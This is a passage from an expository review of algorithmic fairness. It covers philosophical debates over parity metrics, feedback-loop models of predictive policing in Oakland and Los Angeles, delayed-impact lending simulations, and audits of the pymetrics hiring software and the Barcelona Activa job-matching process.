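The two accounts disagree about a minimum height for prison guards. Nobody wronged women by making them shorter on average, so the rule compounds no injustice, but it helps keep women out of a male occupation. The accounts also need different evidence. An employer following Hellman must judge whether injustice probably caused an applicant's lack of skills, while one following Eidelson must forecast the effects of a different rule. If looser mortgage criteria led many new black borrowers into foreclosure,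 Eidelson's argument could favour the stricter criteria, even though they produce a larger racial gap in lending.

### Formal and substantive equality

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) shifts attention from the decision to the institutions surrounding it. Green distinguishes formal equality, which means treating like cases alike at the moment of decision, from substantive equality, which aims to remove the social hierarchies that make the cases unlike. He thinks the study of algorithmic fairness has adopted formal equality, and he tests that approach by imagining a perfect risk assessment.

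In Broward County, a tool that predicted perfectly would flag exactly the defendants who go on to reoffend. It would make no errors, so it would satisfy both predictive parity and equal error rates. But a court that detained everyone it flagged would still detain black defendants at a rate 12 percentage points higher than white defendants, because their recorded reoffending rate is that much higher. Green objects that past and present discrimination helped to create this difference in risk, and that detention adds to the damage because detained people lose jobs and are more likely to be convicted.

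He proposes changing both what happens before the decision and what follows from it. Better schooling, welfare and housing would reduce the disparity in risk before anyone reaches court, and so would decriminalising conduct that legislators once made illegal to control minorities. Courts could also reduce the consequences of a high score by detaining fewer people, or by offering high-risk people support instead of jailing them. In college admissions, the equivalents are better-funded schools for black children and more good careers that do not require a degree.

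Green's factual premise is that social conditions explain the difference in offending. He cites research for this and does not attribute the whole gap to biased arrests. His moral premise is that a court should care about social hierarchy as well as the defendant before it. Defenders of formal equality will object that a judge who releases a dangerous man puts at risk his neighbours, who may belong to the same disadvantaged group. Green replies with evidence that detention reduces offending in the short run but increases it later, with no net effect, and that several places stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without any increase in reoffending. For violent charges, release could well still conflict with public safety.

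Green's reforms only partly resolve the conflict between fairness metrics. He acknowledges that no one can satisfy all the metrics at once when making decisions about individuals in an unequal society. His reforms make the conflict less troubling by narrowing the gap between groups or lowering the stakes of the decisions. They would take years, and courts have to hear cases in the meantime. He still considers the ordinary metrics appropriate where a disparity does not reflect social hierarchy and the decision does not reinforce that hierarchy.

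### Metrics that preserve existing bias

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2021) called a metric bias preserving if a perfect predictor always satisfies it. Green explains the name by noting that such metrics take existing social conditions as a neutral baseline. Equal error rates are bias preserving, but statistical parity is not, because a perfect tool in Broward County would flag the two groups at different rates. Wachter and colleagues argued that bias-preserving metrics fit poorly with European non-discrimination law, which they read as aiming at substantive equality.

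Whether preservation is bad depends on what the metric preserves. If older patients have more tumours, a scanner that finds more tumours in older patients preserves a difference everyone wants preserved. If the outcome is promotion, and biased managers decided the promotions, a perfect predictor reproduces their bias exactly. The mathematical definition is the same in both cases, so somebody has to know how the outcome came about to tell them apart. The label also doesn't show that a deployer should enforce statistical parity instead.

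### Ideal standards in an unjust world

In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) draw on a debate in political philosophy to explain how enforcing parity can go wrong. Ideal theorists describe a perfectly just society and judge the actual one by how far it falls short. Non-ideal theorists start from a particular injustice and ask what causes it and who should correct it. Fazelpour and Lipton see most work on fairness metrics as small-scale ideal theory, in which researchers imagine a world where groups fare equally, measure the gap between that world and ours, and adjust the algorithm until the gap closes.

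The size of a gap between groups is not enough to establish its cause. US higher education departs from statistical parity both between white and black students and between white and East Asian students. The low share of black students stems from well-documented discrimination, whereas East Asian students do well despite past discrimination. With a metric that doesn't take into account which group is which, both gaps count as the same kind of problem.

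Closing a gap can also hurt some of the people it is supposed to help. Lipton and other colleagues studied graduate admissions to a computer science programme, using methods that had to achieve parity between men and women without being given any applicant's gender. The software relied instead on clues to gender, including the applicant's subfield. The example below uses invented numbers to show how this works for 200 applicants and 50 places.

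| | Women in human-computer interaction | Men in human-computer interaction | Women in machine learning | Men in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Admitted without the parity rule | 12 | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| Admitted with the parity rule | 15 | 10 | 5 | 20 |

Before the change, the programme admits 22.5% of the women and 26.7% of the men. Afterwards it admits 25% of each. Women gain two places overall, but women in machine learning, where they are scarcer, lose one. Future applicants may notice, and women may then avoid machine learning.

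Comparisons between groups also miss some wrongs. A judge who denies parole to every prisoner, whatever the facts of the case, has the same denial rate for every group but violates the rights of many prisoners.

The admissions example counts most strongly against methods that seek parity while blind to gender. A university that openly considered gender could favour women in machine learning directly, though this raises the legal problem of direct discrimination. Non-ideal theory also needs ideals, since anyone who identifies an injustice needs some idea of what justice would require. Fazelpour and Lipton keep ideals as hypotheses to revise in light of results, and they accept that many metrics are useful for spotting disparities that need investigation. They do not settle who is responsible for repairing which injustices. An employer whose applicants have had years of unequal schooling did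 not cause that inequality, and may or may not have a duty to offset it.

### Objections to parity from the other side

Fazelpour and Lipton think parity metrics take too little account of history. Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, object to parity because they think it interferes with accurate decisions and can harm the groups it is meant to protect. They think it is often better to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and treat equally risky people alike, which usually means using the same cut-off for everyone. Error rates depend on how risk is spread within each group, so a single cut-off generally gives groups different error rates.

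Equalising loan approval rates can harm borrowers. Suppose a bank does this by lending to another 100 people from a poorer group, each with a 60% chance of default. About 60 of them will default, and many may end up worse off than if the bank had refused. Ignoring a protected characteristic can also do harm. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk, and a court that relies on it may detain women it could safely release.

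*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) extended the criticism to definitions based on cause and effect, such as counterfactual fairness. It proved that when a policy satisfies one of these definitions, there is almost always an available alternative that everyone whose preferences fall in a broad class would prefer. In college admissions, for example, that class includes people who value both academic preparation and diversity.

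Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues concede that calibration does little to guarantee fair decisions, as redlining shows. Their approach also needs sound data on outcomes, which arrest records may not provide. Whether the extra loans hurt borrowers is an empirical question, and the answer would change if the bank offered smaller loans or let people postpone payments. But better data would not answer Hellman's objection. An insurer who treats equally risky people alike charges Amy more, and Hellman objects to this even if the insurer has calculated the risk correctly.

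Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) uses a thought experiment about coins to argue that most of the criteria are not even necessary for fairness. In a version with simple numbers, two rooms hold 100 people each, and everyone has a coin with a known bias. In room A, half the coins land heads 80% of the time and half 20%. In room B, the figures are 60% and 40%. An algorithm reads the bias of each coin and predicts heads whenever heads is more likely.

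The algorithm predicts heads for 50 people in each room, and on average 40 of them get heads in room A and 30 in room B. About 50 people in each room get tails, including 10 in room A and 20 in room B for whom the algorithm predicted heads. The false positive rates are therefore 20% and 40%, and the predictive values are 80% and 60%, even though the base rates are equal. Yet the algorithm uses all the relevant information and ignores which room a person is in, so it is hard to say whom it treats unfairly. Hedden concluded that, of the usual criteria, only calibration within groups could be a necessary condition of fairness.

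Hedden's coin example gives good reason to think that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. It is less informative about courts, where discrimination may have helped create the differences in risk and where nobody can know a person's true risk as they can know the bias of a labelled coin. Hedden's claim is about the algorithm, so he can accept that the society around it is unjust. Both he and Selbst and colleagues deny that statistics alone can settle whether a decision system is just, but they disagree about whether an algorithm can be fair by itself.

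In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen questions comparisons between groups more broadly. He argues that missing one benefit is not unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just. This argument has little force against Hellman or Green, whose examples begin with an unjust distribution. He also argues that justice concerns individuals, whereas group averages hide who gains and loses within a group, as they did for the women in machine learning.

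His remaining argument is that treating indirect discrimination as unjust in itself requires strict egalitarianism, which is vulnerable to the levelling-down objection. On that view, making some people worse off is an improvement in one respect if it reduces inequality, even when nobody benefits. Parity metrics allow this, since the lender with unequal default rates could equalise its error rates by wrongly refusing more people in group B, without giving anyone in group A a loan they would not otherwise have received.

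### Whether algorithms make discrimination easier to detect

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein (2018), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, compared algorithms with the human judgment they replace. A manager who rejects a woman can give a respectable reason afterwards and may believe it. An investigator can rerun an algorithm with a man's name on the form, which she cannot do with the manager's decision, and she can check what the algorithm's designers trained it to predict and whose records they used. In a passage Green quotes, Kleinberg and colleagues add that algorithms "let us precisely quantify tradeoffs among society's different goals".

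Newer methods strengthen the argument. Ferrara describes one that nobody could use on a human manager, in which a second model predicts each person's group from explanations of the first model's decisions. If the predictions are better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently, even if it selects them at equal rates. But for small groups, such as older women from one ethnic minority, a real disparity may be too small for any test to distinguish from chance.

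Kleinberg and colleagues accept that these benefits depend on deployers keeping the data and investigators having access to it. Eidelson, who repeats their point about transparency, also cites work by Selbst and Solon Barocas on how hard it can be to observe and audit algorithms. Even a transparent tool reveals only part of a decision. In the earlier example, comparing the score's recommendations with Judge Jones's rulings would help an investigator discover that Jones made 120 exceptions for white defendants, but it would not show why Jones made them.

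Green objects that such tools show too narrow a range of trade-offs. A tool built to inform a choice between release and detention can show exactly how many detentions each cut-off produces, but not what would happen if the county offered high-risk defendants housing or treatment. This is a fair criticism of relying on such a tool to set policy, but it does not undermine the claim that the tool makes existing discrimination easier to prove.

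### Where the facts run out

Suppose an employer's test ranks Aliyah just below another applicant. Any argument about her will be partly about facts, such as whether the test predicts performance, whether a month of training would close the gap, and whether managers would overrule the ranking. Evidence could settle these questions, and people on both sides should change their minds if it goes against them.

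Suppose everyone agrees that the other applicant would be slightly more productive for two years. A rule that favours the highest predicted productivity selects that applicant. Hellman would give some weight to the injustice of Aliyah's schooling, which might be enough to favour her in so close a case. Eidelson would consider how the employer's choices affect the wider pattern of inequality, and Green would ask why so much depends on getting this job. They could agree on every fact about Aliyah and still disagree about whether to hire her, because they disagree about what an employer owes to people whom others have wronged.

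Developers have to make choices before philosophers agree. In the *Bulletin of the Technical Committee on Data Engineering* (2020), Jared Sylvester and Edward Raff argued for encouraging good-faith efforts at fairness even when the philosophical problems remain open, because such efforts improve on a status quo that is probably unfair. The claim that they improve on it is partly a prediction, and it can fail, as in the example of the women who lost a place in machine learning. Someone has to check it for each system by working out who gains and who loses once the correction is in use.

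## Models and simulations of what follows deployment

A fairness test usually compares groups at a single moment, so a designer who relies on it alone can fall into the ripple effect trap. Formal models and simulations let researchers study the changes that a tool causes over time. Researchers specify a rule for how decisions alter people's circumstances, or the records about them, and work out what happens as the system keeps making decisions. They can try policies that nobody would test on real people, but the results depend on whether the rule is realistic.

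Much of this work concerns feedback loops, in which a system's outputs change the data it later learns from. Predictive policing is the standard example. A police force forecasts crime from its past records, sends patrols to the places where it predicts the most crime, and adds whatever the patrols find to the records.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated predictive policing of drug crime in Oakland, California. They used an algorithm that PredPol, a large US vendor of such forecasts, had published. The algorithm divides a city into grid squares and gives each one a background crime rate plus a boost for every recent recorded crime. The boost fades with time, as aftershocks do. The squares with the highest predicted rates become the next day's hotspots. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, and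 no information about race.

To estimate drug crime without relying on police data, Lum and Isaac combined a national health survey on drug use with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matches Oakland's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. But drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

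They then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same. This first result involves no feedback. The hypothetical patrols added nothing to the records, so the algorithm only reproduced the skew already in them.

In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent patrols and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The algorithm's predictions for the targeted squares increasingly exceeded those for the rest of the city.

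The two results rest on different assumptions. The racial comparison requires that people commit drug offences roughly where they live. Lum defended this assumption in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, writing that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social venues, according to research. The growing gap in the second simulation depends on the 20%, which Lum and Isaac chose rather than measured, but not on where people use drugs.

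According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol objected that it does not forecast drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum replied that records of any crime depend on where police go and which residents call them. That is probably true, but the size of the effect must vary by crime. A burglary usually enters the records because a victim reports it, so an extra patrol changes the burglary count much less than the count for drug possession.

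### Two districts with the same crime rate

To find out why the feedback loop occurs, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to two districts and one officer. In an invented case, districts A and B have the same crime rate, but the police have recorded 60 incidents in A and 40 in B, perhaps because their station used to be in A. The officer patrols one district a day, and only the incidents she discovers enter the record.

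If she always goes where the record is higher, she goes to A every day. Every new recorded incident is then in A, and B's count stays at 40 whatever happens there.

Ensign and colleagues studied a milder rule, under which the officer chooses a district at random in proportion to the record. They modelled this as an urn, here holding 60 red balls for A and 40 black balls for B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If she discovers a crime that day, she adds another ball of the same colour. Since A gets 60% of the patrols, it also gets 60% of the new incidents, so on average its share of the record stays at 60%. In any single run the share settles at a random value, between about 50% and 70% in 95% of runs, so the officer could patrol for decades without learning that the districts are alike.

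Their correction discards discovered incidents in proportion to how often the police visit. The officer goes to A 60% of the time, so she drops 60% of the incidents she finds there and 40% of those she finds in B. If she discovers a crime on half her visits, the chance that a given day adds an incident to A's record is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12. For B it is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12. New entries are now equally likely to come from either district, and the original gap of 20 matters less as the record grows. The table gives the average record after another 1,000 incidents have entered it.

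| How the officer chooses | Incidents in A | Incidents in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting record | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Always the higher record | 1,060 | 40 | 96% |
| At random, in proportion to the record | 660 | 440 | 60% |
| At random, with the correction | 560 | 540 | 51% |

The correction works only if chance plays a part in where the officer goes. If she always went to A, she would have to drop every incident she found, and the record would stay at 60 and 40. The correction also wastes information, so collecting those 1,000 incidents takes far more patrols.

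The random rule does worse when crime rates differ slightly. Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of her visits to A and 11% of her visits to B. If she divides her time equally, B accounts for 11 of every 21 new incidents, or 52%. Once B gets 52% of the patrols, it accounts for 55% of new incidents. Ensign and colleagues proved that B's share approaches 100%, whatever the starting record. In a simulation with Oakland data, 57% of patrols should have gone to the district with the higher estimated crime rate, but the urn model eventually sent all of them there.

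Residents' reports weaken the loop because they come in regardless of where officers patrol. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, the model's formula gives A about 46% of the patrols in the long run, close to the 48% that A's crime rate justifies. The runaway effect is therefore mainly a danger for offences that officers discover themselves. PredPol's own algorithm was less stable than the urn. Its simulated forecasts remained unstable even with many reports from residents, but the correction brought them close to the right ratio on average. A police force could apply the correction without access to the vendor's code, since it only filters the input data.

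All of this assumes that officers discover crime, and residents report it, at the true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledged that their solution might fail otherwise. If officers in A searched twice as many people per patrol as officers in B, A would still appear to have more crime after the correction.

### The Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from real patrols. Three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department took part in a randomised trial between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. On randomly selected days an algorithm had chosen the boxes, and on the others a police analyst had. The officers did not know which. The patrols targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The algorithm was the same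 kind that Lum and Isaac had tested.

The racial make-up of arrests was almost identical on analyst days and algorithm days. In the Southwest division, black people accounted for 66% of arrests on analyst days and 67% on algorithm days, counting only black, Latino and white people. In Foothill, Latino people accounted for 69% on both. Across the three divisions, the difference between analyst and algorithm days was not statistically significant (p = 0.70), and total arrests did not rise significantly in any division.

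After adjusting for the number of days, there were nearly twice as many arrests inside the boxes on algorithm days as on analyst days (326 against 169). Brantingham and colleagues explained this by the higher crime rate in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per recorded crime were similar in two divisions and lower in Foothill. The racial make-up of arrests in the boxes did not differ significantly, but the numbers were small. In Southwest, black people accounted for 70% of arrests in the analysts' boxes (71 of 102) and 76% in the algorithm's (158 of 208). This gap may well be due to chance, but a trial of this size could easily miss a real difference of a few percentage points.

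The trial compared the algorithm with police analysts, who may have been biased themselves. An algorithm that sent patrols disproportionately to black neighbourhoods would pass this test if the analysts had always done the same. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledged that their study could not determine whether the arrests were biased in the first place. They also lacked data on stops and searches, and arrests make up only about 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public.

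The design is also poorly suited to detecting a slow feedback loop. Each division switched at random between algorithm days and analyst days, so incidents from both probably went into the same records. If those records had gradually drifted towards certain neighbourhoods, both sets of maps would have drifted too, so comparing them would have revealed little.

The researchers had a commercial interest in the outcome. The Markup (2021) described the Los Angeles study as research by PredPol's founders, and Brantingham and Mohler had co-written the papers describing the algorithm. The June 2018 manuscript does not mention the company. Random assignment limits how much this interest could distort the results, but an independent replication would be more convincing.

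The trial does not contradict the Oakland simulation, because the two concern different crimes. Officers can choose whether to pursue drug possession, and Brantingham and colleagues themselves thought that pessimism might be warranted if forecasts relied on arrests or on offences that involve such discretion.

### Loans and later credit scores

A system can also change the people it judges, as well as the records about them. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether fairness rules for lending leave a disadvantaged group with better credit scores afterwards. They assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points, defaulting lowers it by 150, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. For someone whose chance of repaying is p, the expected change from getting a loan is

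75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

which is zero when p = 2/3. A loan therefore raises the expected score of anyone with more than a 67% chance of repaying, and lowers it for everyone else.

If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, its own break-even point is an 80% chance of repayment. Its borrowers gain points on average, but it turns away people between 67% and 80% whom a loan would probably help. A fairness rule can do good by getting the bank to lend to people in that range, but it does harm if it pushes lending too far below it.

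In an invented example, a bank receives loan applications from a group of 1,000 people. Of these, 200 have a 90% chance of repaying, 200 have a 75% chance, 200 have a 60% chance, and the other 400 have a 40% chance. The bank lends first to the applicants most likely to repay.

| Loans to the group | Repayment chance of the last borrowers added | Average score change across the group |
|---|---|---|
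| 200 (no fairness rule) | 90% | +10.5 |
| 400 | 75% | +14.3 |
| 600 | 60% | +11.3 |
| 800 | 40% | −0.8 |

A rule that leads to 400 loans helps the group most. With 600 loans, the last 200 borrowers lose points on average, though the group still does better than under the unregulated bank. At about 790 loans, the group's average score does not change, and with more loans it falls.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in about 300,000 US credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a good loan, requiring statistical parity led it to lend so much to black applicants that their average score fell, while requiring equal true positive rates did not. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank was so cautious to begin with that neither rule lowered the average.

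Neither rule is better in general. Liu and colleagues proved that each can cause improvement, stagnation or decline, depending on how scores are distributed in the two groups. Equal true positive rates can make a bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule. Both rules are more likely to help if the bank underestimates the group's ability to repay, because it then starts out lending too little. The 75 and 150 points are modelling choices that determine the break-even point, which would be 50% if a default lowered a score by only 75 points.

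### When fairer lending also helps the lender

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) used the same credit data to ask whether a fairer policy can also end up costing the lender less. In their main simulations, a default costs the lender five times what a repaid loan earns, and a refused applicant's credit score drops by 50 points. Penalizing refusal makes lending look considerably better for borrowers by comparison. With the gains and losses that Liu and colleagues used, a loan now leaves an applicant with a higher score on average than a refusal does when 225p − 150 is greater than −50, which means the chance of repayment, p, is above 44%. Between 44% and 67%, the borrower's score still falls on average, but by less than it would after a refusal.

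The lender can gain by lending to an applicant just below its cut-off because doing so costs it almost nothing today. If she repays, she comes back with a higher score as a profitable customer. If she defaults, the lender can refuse her next time.

Valdrighi and colleagues varied the weight on fairness from 0 to 1 and compared two aims. The first was to reduce refusals in whichever group had more of them. When repayment earned 75 points, any weight below about 0.19 could be replaced by a higher one that made the lender better off, the policy fairer, or both, without making either worse. At a weight of 0.19, the cut-off for black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the cut-off for white applicants stayed the same. When repayment earned 150 points, the weight below which such improvements were possible rose to 0.27.

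The second aim was to equalise the two groups' refusal rates, which the lender partly achieved by refusing more white applicants. White people made up 88% of the sample, so the lost business outweighed the gains, and the lender did best by ignoring fairness. Both policies set a separate cut-off for each race, which the law may prohibit.

The choice of measure also affects whether a lending policy appears to succeed. Valdrighi and colleagues modelled an extreme case in which defaults lower scores and nothing raises them. As the lender accepted more black applicants, the average chance that black applicants would repay fell. The lender's later decisions nevertheless became more accurate, because borrowers who had defaulted were now easy to refuse correctly. A bank that monitored only accuracy would have seen this as an improvement.

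These simulations, like those of Liu and colleagues, cover a single round of lending and repayment. Over several rounds, a recession or a change in interest rates could easily matter more than the cut-off.

### Networks and liability

Lending models treat applicants as separate from one another, but many systems work on networks. Ferrara argues that when such systems optimise for efficiency or accuracy, they can concentrate visibility on people who are already well connected and push others further to the edge of the network. For example, a professional networking site might suggest contacts who share many acquaintances with the user. It would rarely suggest newcomers from a small minority, even if it held no data on ethnicity, because they share few acquaintances with other users. They would then gain few contacts, so the site would continue to suggest them rarely.

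*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) classifies the feedback loops that amplify bias over time and identifies cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness left some subgroups significantly worse off.

Legal rules can have similar side effects. A 2024 US rule bars federally funded health providers from discriminating through their use of clinical algorithms. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that decides how accurate to make a tool for each of two patient groups, and a doctor who decides whether to use it. Accuracy costs the firm more for the disadvantaged group, for instance because the firm has less data on them. If the tool is less accurate for that group, the doctor is liable when she follows a wrong recommendation for one of its members.

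A simplified version with invented numbers shows the problem. The right treatment is worth 100 to a patient and the wrong one nothing. The tool is right for 80% of disadvantaged patients, and the doctor is 75% sure of her own choice, so following the tool is worth 80 on average and ignoring it 75. If she also faces a liability of 50 for each wrong recommendation she follows, the tool's value to her drops to 80 − 0.2 × 50 = 70. That is less than 75, so she stops using the tool for these patients, and they lose the better advice.

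In the full model, once liability is high enough, the firm has a reason to improve the tool for the disadvantaged group, and doctors start using it again. Requiring equal accuracy can still harm both groups. The firm may comply mainly by making the tool worse for advantaged patients, and doctors whom insurers pay for using AI may use it where it is inappropriate. These results assume that doctors know the tool's accuracy for each group and that this kind of liability disappears once the accuracies are equal. In practice, doctors often lack these figures, and a court might still impose liability when the accuracies are equal.

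### Finding out whether a real system behaves this way

No model can establish that a particular police force or bank has any of these problems; someone has to measure the quantities that the researchers assumed. The police in the invented city could assign a tenth of their patrols to A and B by coin toss and compare the incidents discovered per hour. If the rates were the same, and officers behaved alike in both districts, the police would have good reason to attribute the difference between 60 and 40 to past patrols. They could also count how many incidents came from residents' calls, which would indicate how strong a feedback loop to expect.

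A bank has a harder task because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could lend to a few of them at random and track their credit scores, but it would lose some money and might harm the borrowers. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that such experiments raise ethical concerns in some settings, for example if a court decided bail by coin toss. Where nobody can experiment, investigators depend on the records that deployers already keep or on what lawsuits over police technology and similar systems reveal.

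## Hiring systems audited from their own records

Software that screens job applicants leaves a record of who applied and whom it recommended. An auditor can use those records to measure what happened to each group instead of relying on a simulation's assumptions. Two studies published in 2026 used such records on a large scale, one with a vendor's data on 156 employers and the other with five years of data from a public employment agency. New York City requires some employers to commission audits of this kind every year and publish the results.

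### Screening by computer game

The vendor pymetrics screened job applicants by having them play online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people submitted through pymetrics for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. The company supplied the data under an agreement that let it remove confidential business information but not veto the findings.

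After someone applied for a job, the employer sent them to the pymetrics platform to play 12 or 16 games that measured traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the job from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5, who made up 58.2% of applicants on average. The employer then decided whom to interview.

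Positions received 2,404 applications on average, far more than recruiters could read. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treat a missing recommendation as a rejection, although they had no data on the employers' final decisions.

An employer influenced its model mainly by choosing which employees the model would learn from. The model used resemblance to current staff as a proxy for ability, and past hiring had determined who those staff were. The vendor, pymetrics, knew that a model could therefore reproduce past hiring bias, and it tried to remove bias from each model before releasing it. Outside researchers funded by pymetrics inspected seven models and confirmed that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact.

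### Pooled ratios and single jobs

Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of black applicants. The impact ratio for black applicants was 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had published a similar pooled analysis in 2023 and found no gap that would prompt scrutiny.

But nobody applies to all positions at once, and the US guidelines assess adverse impact job by job. Pooling averages a group's bad results in one job with its good results in others. An invented example with two jobs shows how much this can hide.

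| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 60 of 100 | 36 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Second job | 240 of 400 | 240 of 400 | 1.00 |
| Both jobs pooled | 300 of 500 | 276 of 500 | 0.92 |

The first employer would have to recommend 24 more people from group B to treat the groups alike, but the pooled ratio does not show this shortfall. Pooling can also create a gap where no employer has one. Suppose one employer accepts 80% of applicants from every group and another accepts 40%. If group A sends 400 applications to the first employer and 100 to the second, and group B does the reverse, the pooled rates are 72% and 48%, a ratio of 0.67.

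Bommasani and colleagues therefore calculated the ratios separately for each position with enough applicants who had stated their race. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Hundreds of such tests would produce some false alarms by chance, so they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5% of the flagged positions.

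After correction, 82 of the 772 positions that could be tested for black applicants (10.6%) showed adverse impact, as did 47 of 883 for Asian applicants (5.3%). Without the correction, the count for black applicants was 136 (17.6%). Adverse impact against black applicants appeared in 16.7% of computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 3.1% of sales jobs. Disparities by sex alone were rare, with 17 positions showing adverse impact against women and one against men.

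About a tenth of the jobs tested had the problem, but those 82 positions attracted 39,986 applications from black candidates, or 25.87% of all the applications black candidates made. The 82 positions averaged around 490 applications from black candidates, while the other positions tested averaged fewer than 170. This difference is partly a product of the method, because the same gap is easier to detect in a larger pool. Some smaller positions may have had equally low ratios without enough applicants to rule out chance.

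If the software had recommended black candidates for those 82 positions at the rate of the most successful group, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications. The equivalent figure for Asian candidates was higher, at 29,320, because many more of them applied.

About 60% of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact as a result, because they had to leave out positions where too few people had answered. It is less clear whether the applicants who answered resembled those who did not.

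The study also does not measure whether the games predicted job performance or whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers as well. It therefore cannot establish that any employer broke the law.

It is also unclear why models that the vendor had tested for bias produced these gaps. One likely reason is that the applicants for a given job differed from the people in the vendor's tests. If so, even careful testing before release could not have replaced testing on the real applicants.

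### The same people rejected again and again

About 84% of the applicants used pymetrics for only one application, but more than half a million used it for several. Bommasani and colleagues measured how often the software rejected the same person every time. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected for all four. The expected figure would be about 3% (0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03) if the rejection rate for every position were 41.8%, the overall average, and the decisions were independent.

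Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 21 people, received no recommendation at all. The figure for four applications is more reliable because it covers more than 35,000 people. Under a more careful baseline, which used each position's own rejection rate, complete rejection was still more common than chance predicted at every number of applications.

An obvious explanation is that the platform stored an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, and 12 of the games were the same for every job. A woman who played badly in March could have those results used in every application until the following winter. In some cases, two companies also used the same model, which gave her the same score at both, but this affected few applicants.

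Another explanation for the repeated rejections is that some applicants were weaker, and separate employers would have agreed about them. To test this, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment that sent invented applications to 108 large US firms, in which repeated rejection was about as common as chance predicted. This comparison is weak because the experimenters made the invented applicants about equally attractive, so there were no weak candidates for the firms to agree on. Real applicants vary more, and some would be rejected repeatedly even if every employer relied on its own recruiters. Their study cannot separate those rejections from the effect of sharing a vendor.

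Because the software always gives the same output for the same gameplay, the researchers could also see how applicants would have done for other jobs. They had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful applicant received recommendations from 52 of them. But nobody applies for 495 jobs, and when the researchers considered only jobs linked to an applicant's own choices by other people's applications, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of complete rejection below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent of each other.

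Discrimination law gives little help to someone whom every employer rejects because of one set of game results, unless the pattern of rejections follows a protected characteristic. Agencies would also struggle to notice these repeated rejections. Large US employers filed workforce reports each year until the EEOC voted to drop the requirement, but the reports contained only anonymous totals for each firm, so agencies could not use them to tell whether two firms had rejected the same person.

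### Seven stages in Barcelona

The pymetrics data cover only one step in hiring. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, followed candidates through a longer process at Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, which matches registered job seekers with employers. She analysed about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022.

The process has seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to one of its analysts, and the analyst turns the employer's wishes into filters and keywords. The analyst then searches TalentClue, a commercial platform, which returns matching profiles. The analyst picks a shortlist from these by hand, and the employer interviews and hires. The employer's demands, the choice of keywords, the platform's ranking and the analyst's judgment can each eliminate a candidate. The platform lets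 analysts filter by sex and age, but the agency keeps no record of when they do.

The system looks fair to women when judged by the final result. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. The difference was not statistically significant. These shares imply that women were hired at about 93% of the men's rate. The figures come from incomplete records because the agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions after the shortlist.

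The shortlists look less equal once the vacancies are divided by pay and hours.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
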